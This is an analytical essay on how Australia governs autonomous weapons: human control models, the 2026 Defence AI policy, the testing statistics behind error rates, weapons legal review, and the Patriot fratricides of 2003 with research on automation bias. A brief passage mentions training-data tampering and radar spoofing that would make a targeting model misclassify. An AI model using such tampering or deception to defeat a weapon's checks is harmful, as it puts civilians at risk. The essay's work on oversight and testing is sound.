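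Vine applies this approach to a hypothetical armed aircraft. A human supervises take-off and landing, but the aircraft positions itself autonomously during the mission. Its sensors sort possible targets into categories, and an operator can correct them. The aircraft then prepares its weapons and waits for a human to approve the engagement. If it loses communications, it does not attack, and it restricts its own learning so that unchecked data cannot bias it.

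This is the clearest description of human control in the published Australian guidance, and the control it describes is strong at the point of attack. But it is only an example. Under the concept's general rule, commanders choose the level of control for each operation according to what the machine can do and how risky its use would be, and they can still choose the highest level of autonomy.

The concept's terms also allow this. It treats command, which determines what forces should accomplish, as a human function, but a machine may exercise control, which determines how they accomplish it. A "human commanded team" could therefore include a drone that finds and attacks targets without human approval. Campaigners for meaningful human control use the word "control" in nearly the opposite way. Australia complained in 2019 that the word is ambiguous, and the ADF's own usage tends to support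 that complaint.

### A policy on military AI

In April 2024 Sanders noted that Australia had not yet publicly set out its principles for responsible military AI. The Law and the Future of War Research Group at the University of Queensland told a parliamentary inquiry that Defence's management of AI had been "confused and convoluted" from a policy perspective. The group asked for more clarity about who was responsible for the policy, more public consultation and a more active role for Defence, alongside its allies, in regulation. Its research lead, Rain Liivoja, told the same inquiry that IHL is a sufficient foundation, though many of its rules may need renewed interpretation.

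Defence did not answer this criticism directly. Its submission cited existing international law, legal reviews and its "system of controls", and said it was drawing on Australian, British and American policies as it developed its own. This reasonably answers the concern that Defence uses AI without rules, but it does little to show outsiders who is in charge of those rules.

Defence has since published its policy settings on AI. They carry a 2025 copyright date, and Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported their release in March 2026. The settings cover all AI that Defence and the ADF use, in offices and in combat, including the most advanced general-purpose models. Use of AI must be lawful, and controls must be proportionate to the risk. The settings also include five principles, on accountability, effects on humans, explainability, reliability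 and security, and the reduction of bias and unintended harm. They make the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre responsible for governing Defence's use of AI, which meets part of the Queensland group's complaint.

The new settings cover weapons in one short paragraph, which restates the duty to carry out legal reviews and instructs staff to seek legal advice as early as possible. As of December 2026, Defence does not appear to have published a separate policy on autonomous weapons. In *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the campaign group SafeGround complained that Australian policy set no clear limits on autonomy and did not require meaningful human control. The new settings partly address the second complaint through their control models, but they do not limit which targets a machine may select.

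American policy is more specific about who must approve a weapon. Directive 3000.09, which the United States Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless they fall into certain exempt categories. The directive does not define "appropriate" either, but it leaves that judgment to officials who can refuse approval, whereas the Australian settings leave the choice of control model to the Accountable Officer.

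### What reaches the designers

Under the 2020 concept, the drone must be able to operate at more than one level of human control and make assessments that help people comply with IHL. It should also be able to show its reasons for acting. The 2026 settings require that people can trace how its inputs led to its outputs, that it performs reliably in well-defined uses, and that it has provisions for failure. A sensible engineering team would therefore include a switch between approval and supervision, a detailed log and a safe response to a lost radio link.

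The law, the strategy and the published policy do not specify how confident the drone's software must be that it has found a troop carrier before it may attack, so the team cannot tell from them whether 90% is enough. They also do not establish whether the drone may decide for itself that a damaged carrier is out of the fight, or that the people climbing out of it are surrendering. Sanders cites the lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard, who thinks the more relevant issue is which decisions states must not delegate to algorithms. She reports that people from government, universities and the defence industry expressed a similar view at a conference in Queensland. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic also treat what human judgement and control mean in practice as an open question.

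Some of this vagueness is justified, because the right figure depends on the setting and a single one would not suit every weapon. But Parliament can set a rule for a whole class of weapons, as the law on mines shows. It could, for instance, require a person to approve any attack on human beings and leave finer questions to later stages. Without such a rule, the drone's engineers will have to choose a threshold themselves, and the testers and lawyers will receive a weapon that already depends on it.

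## Design, testing, acquisition and legal review

A legal rule has to change form several times before it can be built into a weapon. Suppose the ADF wants a small drone that meets the requirement "attack only military radars". The drone would circle over an area, detect radar transmissions and dive on the radars of enemy air defences, much as Israel's Harpy has done since the 1990s. Radars are among the easier targets for a machine to recognise, because they transmit and each type has a characteristic signal. If the requirement loses some of its meaning even for radars, it would probably lose more for troop carriers or people.

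| Step | Who decides | What "only military radars" becomes | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The official who defines what the service needs, with the maker's engineers | A list of radar types and a confidence threshold | Specification |
| Testing | The test team | A measured error rate | Test report |
| Acquisition | Defence's purchasing group | A standard that delivered weapons must meet | Contract |
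| Legal review | Defence's weapons lawyers, who advise the official accountable for the weapon | Conditions of use | Written review |

In practice, the Australian Department of Defence usually signs a contract before most of the testing, and its lawyers may examine a weapon several times. The department's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020), in force until July 2023, required staff to involve these lawyers at every formal decision point in developing or buying a weapon, and required the lawyers to complete their review before the weapon entered service.

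### Turning "military" into something a drone can measure

Under IHL, a radar is a military objective only if it meets the general test in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. It must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An air-traffic radar at a civilian airport can meet both conditions if the enemy uses it to direct fighters, while an air-defence radar that the enemy has given to a weather service may meet neither. The drone cannot determine these facts from a radar signal.

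The official who defines the requirement therefore has to choose something the drone can measure. The specification might list eleven types of radar that only the enemy's air defences are known to operate, with the frequency, pulse pattern and scan rate of each. The list is narrower than the law allows, because the drone will not attack the airport radar however the enemy uses it. It is also too broad, because the drone will attack a listed radar even if that radar now tracks storms or stands beside a hospital.

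The engineers must also set a confidence threshold. The software scores how closely a signal matches a listed type, and the drone attacks only if the score is above the threshold. To use invented figures, with a threshold of 90 the drone might attack 95 of every 100 listed radars and, by mistake, 1 in 200 civilian ones. With a threshold of 99, it might attack only 80 of every 100 listed radars, but also only 1 in 2,000 civilian ones. Only testing can establish how often the software is right at a given score, because a score of 90 does not necessarily mean that it is right nine times out of ten.

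Whoever chooses the threshold is weighing the lives of civilians near a radar against those of Australian aircrew whom a surviving air-defence battery might shoot down, so the choice is more than technical. Damian Copeland, who has conducted legal reviews for Defence for more than 15 years, leads an initiative to address such questions earlier. According to Australian Defence Magazine, it helps companies make legal requirements a core part of the design instead of adding them at the end.

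The Defence Science and Technology Group, Defence's research arm, has published a method with a similar aim. If a project's ethical risk exceeded a certain level, the contractor would write a plan for meeting Defence's legal and ethical requirements, and Defence could use the plan in its Article 36 review. The publication carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the government's views.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

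Suppose the specification requires that the drone attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian radars it detects. Testers fly it past civilian radars, or play recorded signals into its receiver, and count the wrong attacks. Even if they see none, the true failure rate may be above zero, because a rare fault may not occur during the tests by chance.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

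(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The testers therefore need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

A drone with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the specification allows, has only about a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its true rate would need to be about 1 in 60,000. If the testers see one failure, they need about 4,750 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. The maker will be tempted to blame a single failure on the test equipment and leave it out of the results, so the testers should set the number of trials and define a failure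 before they begin.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the team flies a hundred passes over each of thirty civilian radars. If the drone's mistakes depend mainly on the type of radar, all hundred passes over one radar will tend to have the same result. The team then learns little more than it would from thirty trials, and the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%.

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable and can be quite realistic for a radar receiver, but it covers only the situations that someone thought to simulate. RAND told the parliamentary inquiry that AI-enabled systems can behave in unpredicted ways because of complex and often opaque interactions between their parts (Parliament of Australia). Testing the receiver, the software and the flight controls separately may not reveal such a problem.

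### Other places, other enemies, new software

The 3/*n* bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the team tested the drone over the South Australian desert, the result is little evidence of how it will perform in a busy strait, where hundreds of ships' radars overlap and signals bounce off the water. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call AI systems "brittle" because their performance may fall when conditions differ from those in the training data. They also warn that someone could tamper with that data and make a model misclassify targets in ways that ordinary tests would miss.

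The calculation holds only if the drone meets radars in roughly the mixture that the testers used, and an enemy who learns how the drone works can change that mixture on purpose, for example by making air-defence radars imitate civilian ones. The engineers might then loosen the matching rules so that the drone can still find its targets, which would expose real civilian radars to attack. Trials against radars that do not adapt to the drone cannot rule this out, however many it passes.

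Software updates are a more routine problem. Armed forces regularly revise the libraries they use to recognise radars, because enemies buy new radars and alter old ones. If they add a twelfth type whose signal resembles that of a common ship's radar, the old test result no longer covers the weapon. Retraining can do more damage, because it may unintentionally change how the software responds to other signals. The new version might make half as many mistakes overall and still fail every time on one particular airport radar.

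Strictly, each new version needs its own 3,000 trials. A more practical approach is to keep a large set of recorded signals, run every new version against it, and return to live trials when the results change or the list of targets grows. This catches many errors, though engineers who see the same recordings too often will start to design the system around them.

Frequent updates also have a good military justification. A 2026 article from the Australian Army Research Centre recommends that forces adapt autonomous systems between engagements, in part by updating their control parameters with lessons from earlier missions. A force that did this daily could not repeat a full test programme and legal review each time. It would have to decide beforehand which changes operators may make themselves and which require new tests or a new review. Defence usually requires a new review if a weapon has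 been "materially modified", but Goussac and Liivoja consider it an open question when an AI system becomes "new" enough to need one.

The Australian Department of Defence's 2026 policy settings require "robust Test and Evaluation" but do not specify how many trials this requires or how to treat an update. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) likens the policy to a statement of intent. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, which discusses the growing ties between technology companies and the militaries of the United States and its allies, reports that developers have frequently sidelined thorough testing in favour of rapid development.

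### Writing the error rate into a contract

Defence's Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group buys the ADF's equipment. If prototypes have passed their trials, the group can make the result a condition of payment, so that each delivered batch must attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian signals in an agreed test set. A supplier will take this figure seriously because it affects when it is paid. But the original requirement was to attack only military radars, and a supplier can meet the figure without fully achieving that, because the test measures mistakes on only one set of recordings.

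The contract also determines what Defence can learn later. Goussac and Liivoja point out that private companies hold much of the information and expertise needed for a legal review, but the state must still carry it out. Trade secrets, fear of liability and classification can keep the information from reviewers, who may also lack the technical knowledge to use it. A sensible contract for the radar drone would therefore give Defence the complete test logs, a description of the training data, the right to run its own trials and advance notice of every update. Defence has far more power to obtain these terms before it signs than afterwards.

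Under Copeland's initiative, the purchasing group would require bidders to provide evidence of legal compliance at the tender stage. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, published by Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin in February 2026, similarly argues that procurement can carry legal obligations into practice, but only if states deliberately structure it to do so. Goussac and Boulanin, who followed that paper with an article on Australia in the *Australian Army Journal*, recommend that states publish clear expectations for suppliers of military AI. This would particularly help small Australian firms, which may have excellent engineers but no lawyer familiar with Article 36 reviews.

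### What the legal review adds

According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024), weapons lawyers in Defence's Directorate of Operations and Security Law carry out Australia's legal reviews of weapons in one or more stages. They typically establish whether the item is a weapon, describe its normal use and technical details, and assess it against the principles in the International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons. Those principles forbid weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets and weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering.

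A legal review of a rifle mostly concerns the rifle and its ammunition. The reviewers do not need to assess whether soldiers can tell civilians from fighters, because the army deals with that through training and orders. But the radar drone will itself sort lawful targets from unlawful ones, so its reviewers must assess how well it performs a task that the law gives to people. For this reason, *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) argues that reviews of AI used in targeting must cover the law on attacks as well as the law on weapons. This idea has some basis in Australian practice, since the material that Defence released with its 2020 instruction already refers to the protocol's articles on proportionality and precautions.

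The wording of a review's conclusion also matters more for an autonomous weapon. Defence told the parliamentary inquiry that its reviews ensure weapons are "capable of use" in accordance with Australia's legal obligations. This test is fairly easy to meet, because almost any weapon that can recognise something can be used lawfully somewhere. The radar drone would pass even if the only place it could lawfully be used were an empty desert containing an enemy radar. The conditions attached to a finding that the drone is lawful are therefore much more informative than the finding itself.

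Goussac and Liivoja think a robust review must identify the conditions in which a system can be used lawfully instead of simply permitting or prohibiting it. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) similarly describes a review as a way to restrict a weapon's use wherever it cannot comply with IHL predictably and reliably. For the radar drone, the lawyers might approve attacks on the eleven listed types only, with the software version the testers used, at least 30 kilometres from any civilian airport, and for no more than 40 minutes at a time. Commanders would then have to turn those conditions into orders, and operators would have to understand them.

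The conditions can make up for some of what the specification lost. A required distance from airports and hospitals helps protect places where a mistake would be especially harmful, and a short flight limits how much the facts can change after launch. But if the enemy handed a listed radar inside an approved area to the weather service last week, the conditions would not protect it, because nothing in the drone's signal library would reveal the transfer.

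A review before fielding may also be too early, because a weapon's software can keep changing. Besides Article 36, Goussac and Liivoja find a basis for review in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. That duty continues after a weapon enters service, so it also covers later changes to the software. Copeland's article in the *Australian Army Journal* also discusses the role of legal reviews throughout the period in which a military checks an AI system.

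### Nobody has set an acceptable error rate

Even if testing shows that the drone wrongly attacks no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian radars, the lawyers cannot tell from that figure alone how many of its attacks would hit the wrong target, because that also depends on how many civilian radars there are.

Assume that the drone attacks 80% of the listed military radars it detects and exactly 1 in 1,000 of the civilian ones. Along a busy coast it might detect 500 civilian radars for every military one. For each military radar it detects, it would then make on average 0.8 correct attacks and 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 wrong ones. The share of its attacks that hit civilian radars would be

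0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 38%.

In a remote area with five civilian radars for each military one, the same drone would make 0.005 wrong attacks for every 0.8 correct ones, so about 0.6% of its attacks would be wrong. The weapon and the test report are identical in both places. The lawyers might therefore add a condition that commanders use the drone only where intelligence shows no more than ten civilian radars for each military one, which would keep the share of wrong attacks to about 1.2%.

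IHL sets no maximum rate at which a weapon may mistake civilian objects for military ones, so whether a rate such as 1.2% is acceptable is a policy decision. In 2024, Sanders called for Australia to make that decision, as it had not yet set any such standard. She also wants officials to understand how each risk they accept adds to the total. Otherwise, a series of individually reasonable decisions could produce a weapon whose total risk nobody would have approved.

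The most natural benchmark is a trained crew doing the same job, though the comparison is imperfect. If aircrews who look at the same signals misidentify 2% of their targets, a drone that misidentifies 1.2% seems hard to condemn. But armed forces rarely measure their crews' mistakes with anything like 3,000 controlled trials, so the human figure may be little better than a guess. Drones with the same software also share the same flaws, so an airport radar that confuses one will confuse them all, whereas crews' mistakes vary from person to person. And crews can often look for more information when they are unsure, so the fair comparison may be with a crew that has a camera and time to use it.

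Officials would have to choose a fixed number for each kind of target and setting, and a strict one could keep a weapon out of service even when the alternative was an unguided bomb that would kill more civilians. They still need to set some standard before the trials begin, because it determines how many trials are needed. If they set it afterwards, they may settle on whatever the weapon achieved.

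Senior commanders and ministers should decide how much risk to civilians Australia will accept for a given military benefit. Lawyers can advise on what the law requires, but the decision should not fall to them or to the engineers by default. The Accountable Officer's signature would record who accepted a 1.2% rate, but two such officers could read the same test report and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule.

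### The Commission's objection and the subcommittee's reply

Outsiders cannot tell whether Defence's lawyers have ever attached such a condition to an autonomous weapon. The Australian Human Rights Commission calls Article 36 review a critical safeguard but objects that it lacks transparency and accountability. States do not have to disclose the results, and no mechanism enforces the duty to conduct a review, so the process depends on good faith. The Commission also cites evidence given to a British parliamentary committee that few states have the capacity for such reviews, that no binding guidance exists on how to conduct them, and that a review can quickly become inaccurate if the system learns from new data.

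The parliamentary subcommittee that received this submission was nevertheless satisfied with the existing law. It added that the state would remain responsible if no individual could be, and "strongly urge[d]" Defence to keep meeting its Article 36 obligations when it develops, modifies, acquires or deploys weapons. This does not really answer the Commission's doubt about whether anyone outside Defence could check the reviews, because the subcommittee proposed neither publishing them nor having an outside body check them.

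Defence has good reasons for some secrecy. A published review of the radar drone would give an enemy the eleven listed types and the distance from an airport at which a radar is safe. But Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states could disclose how they conduct reviews, at what points and against which standards, without revealing the result of any particular review. Defence could also show full reviews to a small body with security clearances, just as the Inspector-General for Australia's intelligence agencies can already examine their secret records. Either step would be a considerable improvement and could be taken without a new treaty.

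Australia has been more open about review methods in general. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third in a series of expert meetings on the subject, which the Australian government convened in Geneva with the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. Copeland, Sanders and other lawyers have also worked on a guide to good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. This work could help states that have never conducted a review, but it does not give Australians a way to check the reviews of their own weapons.

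### Weapons that other countries build

Article 36 applies to buying weapons as well as building them, so Australia must review an imported drone even if the exporting country has already done so. The exporting country's review may be of limited use to Australia. The United States, for example, reviews its weapons under national policy, as Goussac and Liivoja note, and has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also has not joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which bind Australia, so American lawyers could correctly approve a weapon that Australian law forbids.

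Test data present a harder problem. An American manufacturer might tell Australia that its radar drone passed 3,000 trials, but decline to reveal which radars it used or how many runs it excluded. Export controls and classification could also prevent it from saying more. Australia could then refuse to buy the drone, restrict it to conditions Australia has tested itself, or run its own trials, which are expensive. The 3/*n* bound is worth very little to a reviewer who cannot check what the *n* trials were, even if it is tempting to trust an ally's test report.

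Joint development under AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, should give Australia better access because its engineers take part from the start, but it also creates new difficulties. In April 2023 the three countries held a trial in Britain in which they exchanged AI models and retrained them while aircraft were in flight. If one country supplies the training data, another writes the model and the third flies the aircraft, a reviewer in Canberra may need evidence from all three. Assaad and colleagues list differences in legal requirements and assurance standards, and the division of responsibility, among the challenges of such projects.

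The partners could settle much of this by agreement before they write any code. The agreement might require them to share a set of test signals, give notice of every retraining, and let each country see the results that its own law requires. Without such an agreement, the partner with the least access may have to rely on the others' conclusions when it reviews a weapon, and any error in their testing will carry over into its review.

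### What Australia is buying

Australia's budget is of limited use for identifying autonomous weapons. Turillazzi notes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* that much of the money for AI comes through programmes for communications, data and command systems. The better-known purchases vary considerably in how autonomous they are.

| System | Purchase or latest milestone | Publicly known autonomy in attack |
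|---|---|---|
| Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine | A$1.7 billion contract with Anduril Australia in September 2025 | Navigates by itself; the government lists strike among its roles, but has not made public who or what would select a target |
| Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet from Boeing Australia | Shot down a target drone with a missile in December 2025 | A person aboard another aircraft authorised that shot |
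| Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition | The government announced the purchase in July 2024 | An operator chooses the target on video and can call off the strike |
| AARGM-ER, an American anti-radar missile | The government announced an order for more than 60 in August 2023 | Aircrew launch it against a radar, and it then homes in by itself |
| Smart sea mines | Defence confirmed in 2023 that it was speeding up their purchase | Once laid, they detonate without further human action when a ship fits their settings |
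| Bluebottle, an uncrewed boat | In service for surveillance | None, as it carries no weapons |

Some descriptions of the Ghost Bat go further than the evidence supports. After its first flight in 2021, a writer in The Forge, a Defence publication, thought it might become the ADF's first fully autonomous lethal weapon. By 2024 the Human Rights Commission still could not establish from public statements whether Ghost Bat or Ghost Shark would select its own targets, and it looked for clues in the jet's name, which comes from a predatory Australian bat. *ADF unveils robotic and autonomous weapons amid calls for stronger ethical guidelines* (Manuel, 2024) reports that the ADF maintains human oversight in its systems. The missile test of December 2025 supports this for one engagement, against a drone over a test range, but does not establish what the aircraft would do in a war if the enemy jammed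 its radio link.

That problem is harder for Ghost Shark because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. While submerged, the submarine cannot easily send a picture of a ship to a person and wait for permission to attack. If Australia wants a person to approve each target, the submarine must surface, raise an antenna or stay near a communications relay, all of which make it easier to find. The designers therefore need to know early whether a person must approve each target, because adding that requirement later might mean changing how the submarine operates.

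The sea mines depend on early decisions more than anything else in the table. Defence has said that they can distinguish military targets from other ships, which is essentially the radar requirement applied under water. An officer decides where to lay a mine and what it should respond to, and a ship may pass over it weeks later with nobody watching. The outcome then depends on how well the designers described a warship, how many civilian ships the testers ran past the sensors, and what limits the lawyers set on where and for how long the navy may leave the mines in place.

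## Training and certification of operators and commanders

Before the ADF could use the radar drone on operations, it would need people who know what the drone can do and where it fails. It would also need reason to believe that they know this, which certification provides. To certify a person or unit, an examiner or senior officer confirms that they have met a set standard and may use the weapon.

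### From the rifle range to the radar drone

Australian forces certify individuals and whole units. Soldiers must pass tests of safe handling and shooting before carrying a rifle on operations, and must repeat the tests regularly. The Navy's Sea Training Group puts ships' crews through simulated fires, floods and attacks, and the Army's Combat Training Centre runs rehearsal exercises for units that are about to deploy.

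Shooting is fairly easy to certify because the results are visible, but it is much harder to see whether a drone operator understands the system's matching scores. A poorly trained operator may, for example, mistake a score of 95 for a 95% chance that the target is military.

The operator must also notice when the surroundings no longer resemble the trials, which requires knowing something about the trials. An operator told only that the drone "passed" will not know that it was tested over a desert and never over a crowded strait. Finally, the operator must know when to call the drone back and for how long that will be possible. If the radio link is likely to fail after twenty minutes, the operator has to resolve any doubts before then. Commanders need most of the same knowledge, because they decide whether to activate the weapon at all.

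### The Tornado

The American air-defence system Patriot shows what can happen when crews lack this knowledge. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado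 GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and that American investigators found no negligence. But much of what the crew relied on was faulty. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and no warning had appeared in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the Patriot battery with the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

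The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here refers to the crew working alone rather than to the weapon's autonomy.

If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The course had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on how to identify a false alarm.

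### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired from the first available launcher. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

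The official summary, as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports it, differs on some points, including whether anyone meant to fire. One battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Their agreement made all of them "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If the official version is right, that agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the batteries used the same kind of radar and software and could easily share an error.

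Accounts also differ somewhat on blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. Hawley thinks the crews acted as they were trained to, and that it was unfair for an Army board to recommend a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Central Command announced no disciplinary action.

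### Where the causes lay

The table sorts the main causes, using the British inquiry for the Tornado and Hawley's account for the F/A-18.

| Area | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The aircraft's IFF could lose power without a cockpit warning | In automatic mode, making a launcher ready was enough to fire |
| Classification | The criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending jet | The system took interference for a ballistic missile |
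| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Crews qualified through rote drills, with little critical thinking |
| Procedure | The battery lacked IFF codes, and planners had not allowed for Patriot positions when they set the aircraft's route | The standby arrangement worked only if the officer remembered which mode the batteries were in |

Many of these causes were years old. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were unlikely to be. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use that mode. Its apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed minds, and the Army then reduced crew training and experience. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. Ding (2024) also treats decisions by procurement officials and contractors as central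 to the case, and blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the companies that wrote the software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war it was used in. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But there were only nine such missiles, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

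These figures help explain why the crews trusted the system. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. Yet it engaged only eleven targets, and two of them (18%) were friendly. An operator who had watched the system handle thousands of friendly aircraft correctly had good reason to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it reported a missile.

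The Tornado case is a problem both for people who want a human to approve every attack and for people who would rely on earlier stages of control. Programmers had set the criteria, instructors had qualified the crew and commanders had issued the rules of engagement. The fully trained crew then wrongly decided to fire, largely because they did what those stages had prepared them to do.

The crew could add little because they had almost no information that the computer lacked. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the jet. The case therefore counts against relying on a person who can only confirm what is on the screen, but not against relying on one with time and a separate source of information.

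The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has drawn lessons from the Tornado shootdown for the Army's air-defence regiment, which was due to receive a new missile system. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake, shooting down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missing another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

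### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews may have trusted the system because they were badly trained, or most people might have done the same in their place. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, can persist despite contradictory information. Several experiments have tried to measure this bias.

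The largest study of automation bias in a military context is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). It asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Australia, to decide within seven or ten seconds whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice, right or wrong, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

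The advice was often correct, so a changed answer does not necessarily show bias. The study also compared different people, so it does not prove that teaching someone about AI would change their behaviour in the same way. Still, the higher figure for the middle group is a reason to be wary of very short courses, which might give operators confidence in a weapon before they understand its limits.

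In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI.

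The cadets seemed no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. This result may partly reflect how the researchers counted rejections. The 516 rejections counted for the cadets are about what one would expect if the 44% were a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519). If so, a cadet who already had the right answer, and so had nothing to change, would count as having rejected the advice.

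Rejecting a system's good advice can be deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it does not prove that training caused the difference. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, all attended one American academy, and were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52%. The adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of training from that of other factors, such as the traits that lead people to choose a military career.

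In the same study, the cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The description made little difference to the civilians. The cadets' response would be sensible in real life, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was no guide to its quality. The result matters for certification because well-trained operators may be especially likely to act on a mistaken test report.

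There is some evidence that professionals show less automation bias in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to check the machine's advice carefully.

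None of these experiments reproduces the long, uneventful watches of a Patriot crew. Participants in the aircraft studies often received wrong advice, whereas a good weapon may operate for months without error. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Supervisors of a more reliable weapon may therefore be less alert.

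### What training changed after 2003

The US Army changed its Patriot training. Hawley reports that trainees now practise on situations like the two shootdowns and learn to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. But courses did not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming really proficient. Similar mistakes kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

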